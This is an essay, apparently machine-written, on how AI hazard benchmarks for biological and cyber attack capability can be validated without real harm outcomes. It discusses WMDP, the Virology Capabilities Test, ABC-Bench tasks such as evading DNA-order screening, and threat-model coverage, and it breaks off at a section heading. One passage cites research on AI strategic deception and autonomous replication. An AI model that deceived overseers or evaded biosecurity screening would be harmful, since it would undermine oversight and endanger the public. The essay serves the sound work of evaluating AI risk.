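# Construct validation of AI hazard benchmarks when there is no harm outcome to check them against

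## Hazard tests and the missing outcome

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks meant to show whether an AI model has knowledge or skill useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Developers and governments use the scores to judge how dangerous a model is and how much protection it needs. The usual way to check a test is to compare its scores with the outcome it should predict, but grave attacks made possible by AI have happened too rarely, if at all, to allow this comparison. Psychologists had a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In the 1950s they developed construct validation, a way of gathering evidence that scores mean what people take them to mean when there is no outcome to check them against.

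In September 2026 Anthropic published the system card, a report on capabilities and safety, for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.58 on one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. Human experts had averaged 0.221, and Anthropic counts any score at or above that average as notable. Anthropic took the result, together with its other tests, as evidence that the model may cross a threshold called CB-1. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models it treats as having this ability, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who can be exempted from screening, and stronger security against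 theft of the model's weights.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5, the public version, passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This restriction is partly due to a separate concern about novel weapons. The successor models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), are also split into a guarded public version and one for approved organisations.

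The VCT score did not decide any of this alone. In June 2026, when the earlier Mythos 5 scored 0.56, Anthropic called its automated tests "one indicator among several" and said that it would assume CB-1 ability unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic already made this assumption for several Claude models. OpenAI was similarly cautious with GPT-5, switching on biological safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under a default like this, a high score changes little, but a low score could become the reason for leaving safeguards off. We therefore need to establish both whether 0.58 on the VCT means what Anthropic takes it to mean and whether 0.10 would have meant that the model was safe.

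### The main kinds of test

The simplest hazard benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cost more than $200,000 to develop. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber security. Cyber questions make up 54% of the total, so a pooled percentage mostly reflects performance on cyber security. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right.

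A public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the WMDP team wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. They based these questions on threat models, which are stage-by-stage accounts of how an attack might proceed. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the knowledge together in the right sequence of steps. In their tests, Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly, but few people would infer from this that it could guide someone through building a weapon.

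Troubleshooting questions, in which the model must work out why an experiment went wrong, are closer to practical work. The VCT is the main example. A respondent must mark every correct statement in a list and no incorrect one, so guessing rarely works, which helps explain why experts averaged only 0.221. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another AI model, the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The same report lists 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need an image. Beam's developers used only the other 107. Anthropic used a version with images, so two developers can both report a "VCT score" based on different sets of questions.

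In an agentic task, the model gets tools, such as a command line and web search, and must produce a finished piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) contains three such tasks in biology. The model must design short DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguise fragments from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and write code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Software grades the results against fixed criteria. The team paid biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience to attempt the tasks without AI help, allowing up to five hours for each. These experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the three tasks, in that order. Excluding refusals, every AI agent in the study beat the median expert on all three.

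Hacking challenges serve the same purpose for cyber security. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or server to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and its answer is scored by whether it matches. Cybench is a collection of these exercises from past hacking competitions. Unlike WMDP's cyber questions, which a model can answer by recognising the right option, capture-the-flag exercises have no options to choose from.

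### Checking a test against an outcome

A university can check its admissions test quite directly. It admits a class, waits a year and compares each student's test score with the grades that followed. Specialists in testing call the grades a criterion, meaning an observed outcome against which to check the scores, and the check itself is criterion validation. The usual summary is the correlation between the test scores $X$ and the outcome $Y$:

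$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{s_X \, s_Y}$$

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive when high scores go with good outcomes. The standard deviations $s_X$ and $s_Y$ measure how much each quantity varies. An $r$ near 1 means the test ranks students almost exactly as their grades do, and an $r$ near 0 means it is useless for this purpose.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which applies ideas from psychological testing to AI evaluation, distinguishes two versions of the check. Predictive validation compares test results with a later outcome, like the grades, while concurrent validation compares them with results from an already validated test under the same conditions. Hazard testing has no adequate outcome or validated test to use for these comparisons.

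The most obvious obstacle is that the harm is rare. Suppose that 20 models have taken a hazard test and nobody has used any of them in a mass-casualty attack. The outcome is zero for every model, so $s_Y$ is zero, $r$ is undefined, and the data provide no evidence for or against the test. A single attack would provide only weak evidence. Even if the scores had nothing to do with harm, there would be a one in four chance that the attacker had used one of the five highest-scoring models.

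Evaluators can't wait for more events, because the test is meant to prevent them. Prevention also distorts the record of harm. If a test ranked the 20 models perfectly and developers responded by putting effective safeguards on the top five, attackers would turn to the sixth model and those below it. The record would then show harm coming from lower-scoring models, and the test would look useless or even backwards because people had acted on it. Universities face a milder form of this problem, since they never see the grades that rejected applicants would have earned.

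After an attack, investigators might recover conversations in which the attacker consulted a model. To establish that the model contributed to the harm, they would still have to show that the attacker would have failed, or done less damage, with only textbooks, search engines and knowledgeable friends. A real attack has no control group for that comparison. An uplift study creates one by comparing people with and without AI help on a harmless task. The evidence is somewhat better for cyber attacks, because they are common and AI agents have already broken into real systems.

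Some test makers have looked for a substitute for the missing harm outcome. While writing WMDP, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. They later tested Zephyr-7B and a larger model, Yi-34B, on these questions before and after training that removed hazardous knowledge. Each model did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, which is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues also claim that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The evidence for that is much weaker, because the withheld questions came from the same writing process and used the same format, and only two models were tested.

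Liu and colleagues came closer to checking their robot task against a physical outcome. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts for a real laboratory robot while a human assistant described the setup and passed back error messages. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs. Success at this task can therefore carry over from a simulation to a laboratory. But the procedure was routine and used harmless DNA from a supplier's kit. They also tested only one model, so the trial cannot show whether higher-scoring models would succeed more often in the laboratory than lower-scoring ones.

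The same gap exists beyond weapons. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, which might leave developers unable to predict or steer an AI system. They adopted the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but left out criterion validity because no gold-standard measure of these properties exists. They also could not validate their own rules for combining the evidence, because there is no independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. They do not expect incidents to fill the gap reliably, because in the most severe cases people may be unable to detect the incident or trace it to its cause.

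### Evidence that does not need the outcome

The ability to help a novice carry out a biological attack is a construct, which a test can indicate but nobody can observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues adopt the standard professional definition of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this view, which some theorists reject, validity applies to interpretations of VCT scores rather than to the VCT itself. A score of 0.58 provides much of the support needed for the claim that Mythos 5.1 answers virology troubleshooting questions better than the experts did. The claim that the model could significantly help a novice obtain and deploy a weapon needs far more support, because it also covers acquisition, manual skill, planning and the novice's own ability to use the advice.

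Five kinds of evidence can support or weaken the larger claim even when there is no attack to compare test scores with. Evidence about content shows whether the items cover the knowledge and skills an attacker would need. Evidence about the answering process shows how the model reached its answers. If a model picks the right option by eliminating badly written alternatives, its correct answer is not evidence of virology knowledge.

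Evidence about precision concerns how much a score would change if someone repeated the test with different items or settings. Its main measure is reliability, the share of the differences in scores that is not measurement error:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{error variance}}{\text{variance of observed scores}}$$

If the scores of a mixed group of models have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 20 of it, the reliability is 0.80. Among a few leading models of similar ability, the variance might be only 25. With the same error of 20, reliability drops to 0.20, and the ranking of those models is mostly noise. For example, Anthropic's system card reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old implementation of the VCT, but the order reversed on an updated implementation, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences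 as meaningful, and they are too small to affect the comparison with the experts' 0.221. The reversal does show that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models is weak evidence about which is more capable.

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing scores across tests. VCT scores should agree with scores on other tests of practical virology, including tests in a different format (convergent evidence), and agree less with scores on subjects such as law or history (discriminant evidence). The last kind comes from testing predictions. If the VCT measures practical virology knowledge, then removing virology papers from a model's training data should lower its VCT score and leave its history score about the same. Researchers can run this experiment, and the result might contradict the theory.

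Salaudeen and colleagues divide validity differently, into content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity. They place convergent and discriminant evidence under construct validity. External validity concerns whether a result holds in other settings, and consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test.

All this evidence helps detect two basic faults in a test. The test may leave out part of the construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or its scores may depend on something other than the construct, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. Uuk and colleagues check each study for both faults by asking whether the evaluation misses important aspects of the construct and whether outside factors influence its results.

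ABC-Bench has the first fault, as its makers acknowledge, because its three tasks do not cover every step on the path to a hazardous DNA sequence. WMDP has it too, because Li and colleagues left out material about the release of potential pandemic pathogens to avoid helping attackers. Such omissions can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A model might pass every item but be no use at a step the test omits, or score poorly but still be able to help an attacker at that step.

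A change in writing style can be enough to move a model's hazard score across a safety threshold. In Anthropic's June system card, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology planning task, below the company's 0.80 threshold for notable capability, although the older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the grading rubric rewards, and did not believe that the model had become less capable.

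Anthropic has stronger doubts about a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but the automatic grading can reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would never produce a functioning virus. The company now doubts that the results meaningfully indicate whether the designs are biologically viable, and it plans to drop the test. Anthropic reached this view by examining what the grading rewards, without an attack to learn from.

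## Stating the claim and the relations it predicts

Evaluators have to state what a hazard score should show before anyone can check it. When Mythos 5.1 scores 0.58 on the VCT, an evaluator might claim that the model answers these questions better than the experts did, that it can troubleshoot virology experiments, or that it would help a novice build a biological weapon. "Dangerous virology capability" could mean any of these, so people who use the phrase can easily collect evidence for the first claim and then act as if they had established the third.

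The claim about the questions concerns something directly observable. Supporting it requires a correct answer key, similar conditions for the model and the experts, and enough questions to make luck an unlikely explanation. The troubleshooting claim concerns a construct, so supporting it also requires evidence that the questions represent the ways virology experiments fail, and that the model would still find the fault without a list of statements to choose from. The weapon claim requires still more evidence, because it also depends on the novice and on steps outside virology.

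Salaudeen and colleagues give a parallel from mathematics. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, because the techniques overlap, but poor evidence that it has reached a human expert's level of mathematical reasoning. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measured. They also ask whether the claim depends on an intermediate construct. The weapon claim does, because the score has to indicate troubleshooting ability, and that ability has to be useful to a novice.

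Each uncertain step weakens the support for the weapon claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator is 95% sure of the claim about the questions, 80% sure that a model with such results can troubleshoot real experiments, and 40% sure that a model with this skill would get a novice to a weapon. The VCT then gives the weapon claim support of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40, or about 30%. The true danger could be higher, because the model might help with a toxin even if it were no help with virology. For the same reason, a score of 0.10 would not show that the model is safe. Safety is a separate claim, which needs evidence that other routes are closed and that elicitation (the prompting, tools and training evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance) was good enough.

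An evaluator who cannot support the weapon claim can still keep the test. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a measurement too narrow to support a broad claim may still be good evidence for a smaller one.

### What it takes to measure a construct

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test a measure of a construct, and this affects which evidence an evaluator would collect. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking set of laws a nomological network. A law can be a modest statistical tendency, and it can connect two constructs, a construct and an observable measure, or two observable measures. Some of the laws must involve observations, or the data could never contradict the network.

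In their invented example, someone proposes a test, X, as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam, but this would also fit if X measured academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class, career aims or values. A measure of ambition should have correlated with some of these, so the ambition explanation now looks poor. No single correlation is high enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, and the case for X rests on the whole pattern.

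A network of predicted relations can also become more reliable than the standard it started from. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why, so nobody now checks a thermometer by touch. Hazard testers have only rough standards, such as virologists' judgement, but the history of the thermometer suggests that a rough standard can be enough to begin with.

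Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, put more weight on use, arguing that the evidence has to support the actions people base on the scores as well as the interpretation. Michael Kane, who refined this approach, proposed that evaluators write down every inference between the raw answers and the decision and then ask how plausible each one is. For the VCT, the first inference is scoring, that the grading rewards right answers. The second is generalisation, that another set of similar questions would give about the same score. The third is extrapolation, that the model would do as well with real failed experiments. The last is a decision rule, for example that a model this good at troubleshooting should have safeguards. The evaluator can look for the weakest inference and work on that.

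When researchers cannot compare scores with a criterion, perhaps because the sample is too small or the criterion too unreliable, Messick allows other evidence to carry more weight, provided there is a compelling argument that it justifies the test's use. He also separates harm caused by a faulty test from harm that results from using an accurate one. If Fable 5 passes a vaccine researcher's question to a weaker model because an inflated score triggered the safeguards, that is a measurement problem. If the model really is dangerous, the researcher's lost time is for policymakers to weigh.

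Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has evidence for it, and no number of supportive correlations can make a test valid. AI testing offers some support for this view. As developers train larger models on more text, scores in virology and history tend to rise together. They might correlate at 0.9 across a wide range of models, but a history exam still doesn't measure virology. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

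### Whether networks suit hazard tests

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity is the best one for large language models (LLMs). He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for specific concepts and tasks, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but he sees no comparable success with broad abilities. He criticizes Messick and Kane for saying much about what may follow from a score but little about what the construct is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them.

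Freiesleben's procedure has four steps, which he illustrates using reasoning ability as the example. The evaluator starts by defining the network, before writing any questions. Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities for this step. The theory places narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities such as reasoning, and the broad abilities under a general factor. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

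The second step is to design a benchmark for each narrow task. Its questions should represent the task and be new to the models, and its scores should agree with those from independent benchmarks of the same task. If people use the score as a proxy for a real-world ability, it should also predict that ability. In the third step, the evaluator combines the task scores into a weighted score for each ability, computes it for every model on a leaderboard and checks whether the abilities correlate as the network predicts. If they don't, the last step is to change the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first.

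Hazard testers have trouble with the second step because they have no outcome to predict. They can carry out the rest of the procedure, but they need to rely on Messick to justify continuing without a criterion, and they should tell readers plainly that one of the checks is missing.

Freiesleben also answers the objection, which he quotes from Borsboom and colleagues, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." He replies that if a real ability causes the scores, systematic correlations should be among its effects, so failing to find them counts against the test. If there is no such cause, he argues, a good fit between network and data still gives some justification for describing models in words like "reasoning". This is a fair reply, but it makes the right correlations necessary, not sufficient, because a virology test that measured only general ability could still correlate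 well with other virology tests.

Cronbach and Meehl's network can also include experiments that change the test-takers, which Messick thought probably more illuminating than correlations between tests. Language models are unusually good subjects for such experiments because a model can be trained without virology papers, whereas nobody can remove what a person has learned about viruses. Training a model this way could give the evaluator evidence about what causes its score, which is much closer to what Borsboom and colleagues asked for. It would still not show whether the missing knowledge was practical skill or textbook facts.

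A bigger difficulty is that hazardous capability, unlike reasoning, has no mature theory. Threat models help test makers decide what to ask, but they do not predict how strongly skill at one stage of an attack should correlate with skill at another across AI models. An evaluator who specifies those correlations is guessing, at least at first.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination the theory would not predict. He still prefers to start from the human theory, partly because people who hear that a model can "reason" will take the word to mean what it means for a person. That reason matters less for hazard tests, whose users care mainly about what the model could help someone do.

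Cronbach and Meehl expected a new construct to begin with few relations and a loose definition, so a sparse network is acceptable at first. But until a test's predictions have held up, they thought it should only suggest possibilities for other evidence to confirm, not settle a final decision. By that standard, Anthropic's description of its automated tests as one indicator among several is about right. In psychology, however, Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* reports that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

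Freiesleben's case for networks therefore applies only partly to hazard benchmarks. A network suits the troubleshooting claim, because researchers can name related tests and make the comparisons. The weapon claim also depends on the novice, the materials and the safeguards, so it is hardly about an attribute of the model, and Kane's chain of inferences handles it better. Freiesleben expects the network account to benefit from Messick and Kane's tradition if attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. That shift has already happened with hazard benchmarks, since a company can use a score to help decide whether to switch on safeguards.

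### A network for virology troubleshooting

Practical virology troubleshooting here means the ability to work out, from a description of a failed virology experiment, what probably went wrong and what to change. Suppose 30 models, ranging from weak to strong, take the VCT and several other tests. The models' safeguards are off, so that a refusal is not mistaken for a lack of ability. If the VCT measures practical virology troubleshooting, six relations should hold. The strengths in the table are illustrative judgements, not findings, and an evaluator should set such figures before seeing any scores.

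| What the evaluator relates to the VCT score | Sign | Expected strength | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an open-answer test of virology troubleshooting, with virologists as graders | Positive | Correlation of about 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| Score on a textbook virology test | Positive | Correlation of about 0.6 | Below 0.3, or 0.75 and above |
| Score on a history exam | Positive | Correlation of about 0.4 | As high as the correlation with the open-answer test |
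| Removal of virology papers from a model's training data | Negative | VCT score falls by at least 0.15, history score by 0.02 at most | VCT score holds steady, or both scores fall alike |
| Experience in virology, comparing virologists with equally senior biologists from other fields | Positive | Virologists ahead by about 0.8 standard deviations | Virologists have no lead |
| Novices' success in a harmless laboratory task with a model's advice | Positive | 30% succeed with a model that scores 0.20 on the VCT, 45% with one that scores 0.60 | Higher-scoring models help no more than lower-scoring ones |

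The figure of 0.7 for the open-answer test allows for measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

If the two tests measure nearly the same ability, their error-free scores might correlate at 0.9. If each test has a reliability of 0.80, the evaluator should expect an observed correlation of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. Among a few leading models of similar ability, where reliability might be only 0.20, the expected correlation falls to 0.18. The evaluator therefore has to state which group of models a prediction covers. Otherwise, the VCT could look invalid only because the models were too similar.

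Thirty models is also a small sample. If the correlation in a very large group were 0.72, about 95% of samples of 30 would give a figure between 0.49 and 0.86, so the table treats only a result below 0.5 as a failure. For a correlation of 0.40 with history, the range is 0.05 to 0.66, which overlaps with the first, so a sample could by chance fail to show a real difference. Models from the same family resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than 30.

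The correlation with the textbook test could be too low or too high to fit the prediction. A correlation below 0.3 would be odd, because a troubleshooter needs to know some virology. If both tests have reliabilities of 0.80, the highest correlation to expect is 0.80, so a correlation of 0.75 would mean that the VCT adds almost nothing practical to a test of book knowledge. Cronbach and Meehl would similarly distrust an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren.

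Some relation with history should be expected, because models share a general factor, a single dimension of overall ability. Models that do well on one benchmark therefore tend to do well on most others. The relevant comparison is whether the VCT agrees more closely with the other virology tests than with history, and a full matrix of subjects and formats makes that comparison more precise.

The comparison between virologists and other biologists tests what the questions require of people, but a model might answer them differently. Only the laboratory prediction bears directly on the weapon claim. The predicted relation is modest because a novice's manual skill, equipment and luck also affect the result. If any of the six predictions fails, the problem may be in the VCT, the other measure or the network, and that result alone cannot show which.

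Cronbach and Meehl thought that researchers could usually hope only for rough limits on a test's validity, not a single percentage. Suppose that creativity is defined as having nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable differences in creativity test scores have nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. The share then lies between 36% and 84%.

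A correlation of 0.40 between the VCT and a history exam would also give 16%. But before treating that 16% as contamination, an evaluator would have to decide whether general ability is part of virology troubleshooting, and a good troubleshooter plausibly needs some. Users may disagree about this. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Likewise, a developer might count general reasoning as part of the hazard, while a regulator wants to know about the model's ability in virology specifically. They need to agree on a definition before testing begins, or at least publish where they differ.

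## Checking whether the questions cover the hazard

Once a developer and a regulator agree on what a hazard score should show, they can check whether the questions cover it. To support the claim that a model would help a novice build and use a weapon, the questions have to cover the whole course of an attack. An evaluator can check this without running the model, by comparing the questions with a list of what an attacker would have to do.

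The evaluator should write the list before reading the questions, or the test's existing topics will shape it. The evaluator then marks how much of each step a computer-based test could cover. Next, the evaluator assigns each item to the step it bears on most directly, ideally while a colleague does the same separately, and sets aside items that fit no step. This gives a count of items for every step, including steps with none. The table gives invented figures for a 100-item biology test and one model that took it.

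| Step | What a test on a computer can reach | Items | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Most of it | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Acquisition | Knowledge of what an attacker needs, not success in getting it | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Production | Knowledge and fault-finding, not manual skill | 75 | 66 (88%) |
| Delivery | Some knowledge, though the questions themselves may be hazardous | 0 | Not tested |

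The model's total score of 73% mostly reflects production, because 75 of the items concern it. Giving the three tested steps equal weight would lower the score to 47%. Neither figure covers delivery. An attacker has to get through every step, so the separate rows are more useful to a decision-maker than any average.

### Starting from the attack

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, made a much fuller list for bacterial weapons. They divide an attack into nine categories, from deciding to use a biological weapon to avoiding detection. The categories contain 27 elements, which in turn contain 117 tasks. Each task has a set of queries, which are questions an attacker might ask to complete it, so an evaluator can trace every query back to a task.

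Ten biosecurity experts commented on the team's first outline and then listed the tasks. The team asked for tasks specific to biological weapons and likely to stay necessary for at least five years. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful and estimated how much AI could contribute to it. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 queries. The team reduced these to 1,361, mainly by merging duplicates and removing queries that were unclear, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general.

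Ackerman and colleagues developed the framework to address faults they saw in earlier tests such as WMDP, which have many questions but do not tie them to tasks. A model might get only 25% of the questions right, but those answers could together explain how to complete one task, and the average would then understate the danger. In another of their examples, one model gets 40 of 100 questions right, four in each of ten groups. A second gets 50 right, with every question correct in five groups and none in the rest. If the groups were steps in an attack, the second model would greatly help someone who could manage the other five steps alone, but would not be much use to anyone else.

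They also object that earlier tests concentrate on sophisticated threats, although less skilled attackers are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model's help. They think existing tests also neglect steps that are not strictly biological, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection. They report that models helped substantially with such steps in the team's own experiments, but they do not describe the experiments, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence.

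The framework still has the weighting problem. It has 279 queries on acquisition and 30 on enhancing an attack's effects, so a pooled score based on those proportions would give acquisition more than nine times the weight. The counts depend on how many tasks the experts listed and how many questions the writers thought of, not on how important each category is. Reporting each category separately avoids the problem.

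The filtering also makes gaps harder to interpret. Removing queries that a search engine can answer is sensible if the aim is to measure what AI adds. But a step may then have few items either because attackers need no AI for it or because nobody wrote good questions about it, and a coverage report should include the reason. The queries about terrorism in general were set aside for other safety tests. Until someone runs those tests, part of the non-biological gap that Ackerman and colleagues criticised will remain.

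Their paper covers only the queries, which still had to be turned into prompts for a model, and it leaves out viruses and AI systems connected to automated laboratories. The team also withheld the task list and the details of four categories because these could serve as a blueprint. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the mapping, a problem most hazard tests share because of secrecy.

Other test makers use simpler lists. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used question sets that span the five stages of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of biological design, takes its eight risk categories from sources such as the Biological Weapons Convention, American executive orders and the EU AI Act. These categories tie the test to governments' concerns, but they are not steps in an attack, so a test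 could have items in all eight and still omit acquisition or delivery.

### Questions from ordinary laboratory work

A question can belong to the right step and still be unlike any problem people face at that step. ProtocolQA, part of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, plants an error in a published laboratory protocol and asks the model to find it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that these planted errors resemble real ones, and add that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

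*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) bases its questions and grading criteria on changes that scientists made to published protocols when adapting them to their own experiments. The scientists were users of Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work. The benchmark has 149 tasks from 96 protocols, each reviewed by at least two scientists with a doctorate and three years' experience. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models did worse where the answer depended on an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach.

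The method makes the tasks realistic, but the set is not representative because Sivakumar and colleagues selected difficult ones. The scores may therefore not reflect the routine adjustments that fill most of a scientist's day. Sivakumar and colleagues also did not measure whether a model's advice improves an experiment. Hazard evaluators face a further problem because the scientists were doing ordinary research, and nobody has a comparable record of the changes attackers make. In a table like the one above, these tasks would fall under production, if anywhere.

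The VCT deliberately leaves out openly hazardous material, so using it as evidence about weapons means assuming that skill with permitted virology carries over to the excluded kind. That is plausible where the techniques are the same. The newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test narrows the gap with 100 questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam scored 61% on this test and 52% on the text-only part of the VCT, about 30 points above the human reference score in each case. These results are consistent with the skill carrying over, but they come from a single model, and both tests ask for knowledge in the same format. Even on a test with good coverage, a question is a poor measure of skill if the model can guess the answer from the wording of the options.

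### What developers' collections of tests leave out

Few test makers expect one benchmark to cover a whole attack. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind ABC-Bench, aims for each test to measure one specific capability and for a suite of tests to cover a route of attack. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend tasks that correspond to individual steps on a path to harm. Narrowness is therefore not a flaw in a test, but a developer who combines several narrow tests has to check what they cover together.

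Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. As far as they knew, four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran any. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down. But the companies' tests did not measure physical skill at the bench, and they barely covered access to laboratories and equipment, if at all.

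The evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the risk. They also regarded a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk. But that depends on what the questions cover, since a poor score on production questions is little reassurance about an attacker who needs help with planning.

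By late 2026 developers had more and harder tests, but these still mostly covered laboratory knowledge and design. Beam's developers ran six automated biology benchmarks. Four consist of scientific or laboratory questions, and one measures refusals. The sixth was ABC-Bench, from which they used the two DNA design tasks but not the laboratory robot task. They also ran a small planning exercise with people that involved no laboratory work. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduced the refusal test, describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often small or narrow in scope.

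For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added an expert review of the whole process of developing a weapon. The reviewers found the model very strong at logistics, operational tradecraft and choosing scenarios. These skills are similar to the non-biological steps that earlier benchmarks neglected, so a total score on those benchmarks would miss some of the model's greatest strengths. A coverage report should give expert review its own column. Expert review is better than no evidence about a step, but it relies on a few people's ratings, and another developer cannot repeat it exactly.

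### Skill, materials and persistence

Some rows stay empty because their steps are hard to turn into questions. People learn many laboratory techniques by practice and cannot fully put them into words. A written question can test whether someone knows what to do next, but not whether they could do it.

A model's help with obtaining materials is hard to test for another reason. Experts can grade a model's plan for obtaining equipment, but whether the plan would work depends on suppliers, money, credentials and whether anybody becomes suspicious. An evaluator who followed the plan to find out might break the law and would create part of the hazard the test is meant to prevent.

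Tests are too short to measure persistence. An attacker might spend months on failed attempts, whereas Beam had at most two and a half hours for each attempt at a DNA design task. Longer studies with people only partly solve this because, as Ho and Berg note, real attackers may have more time and determination than the participants.

How much these gaps matter depends on the claim. A benchmark can support the troubleshooting claim without testing manual skill and persistence, but supporting the weapon claim requires studies of people at work, such as the laboratory trial by the organisation Active Site. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, because virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also point out that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

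### Why chemistry has fewer tests

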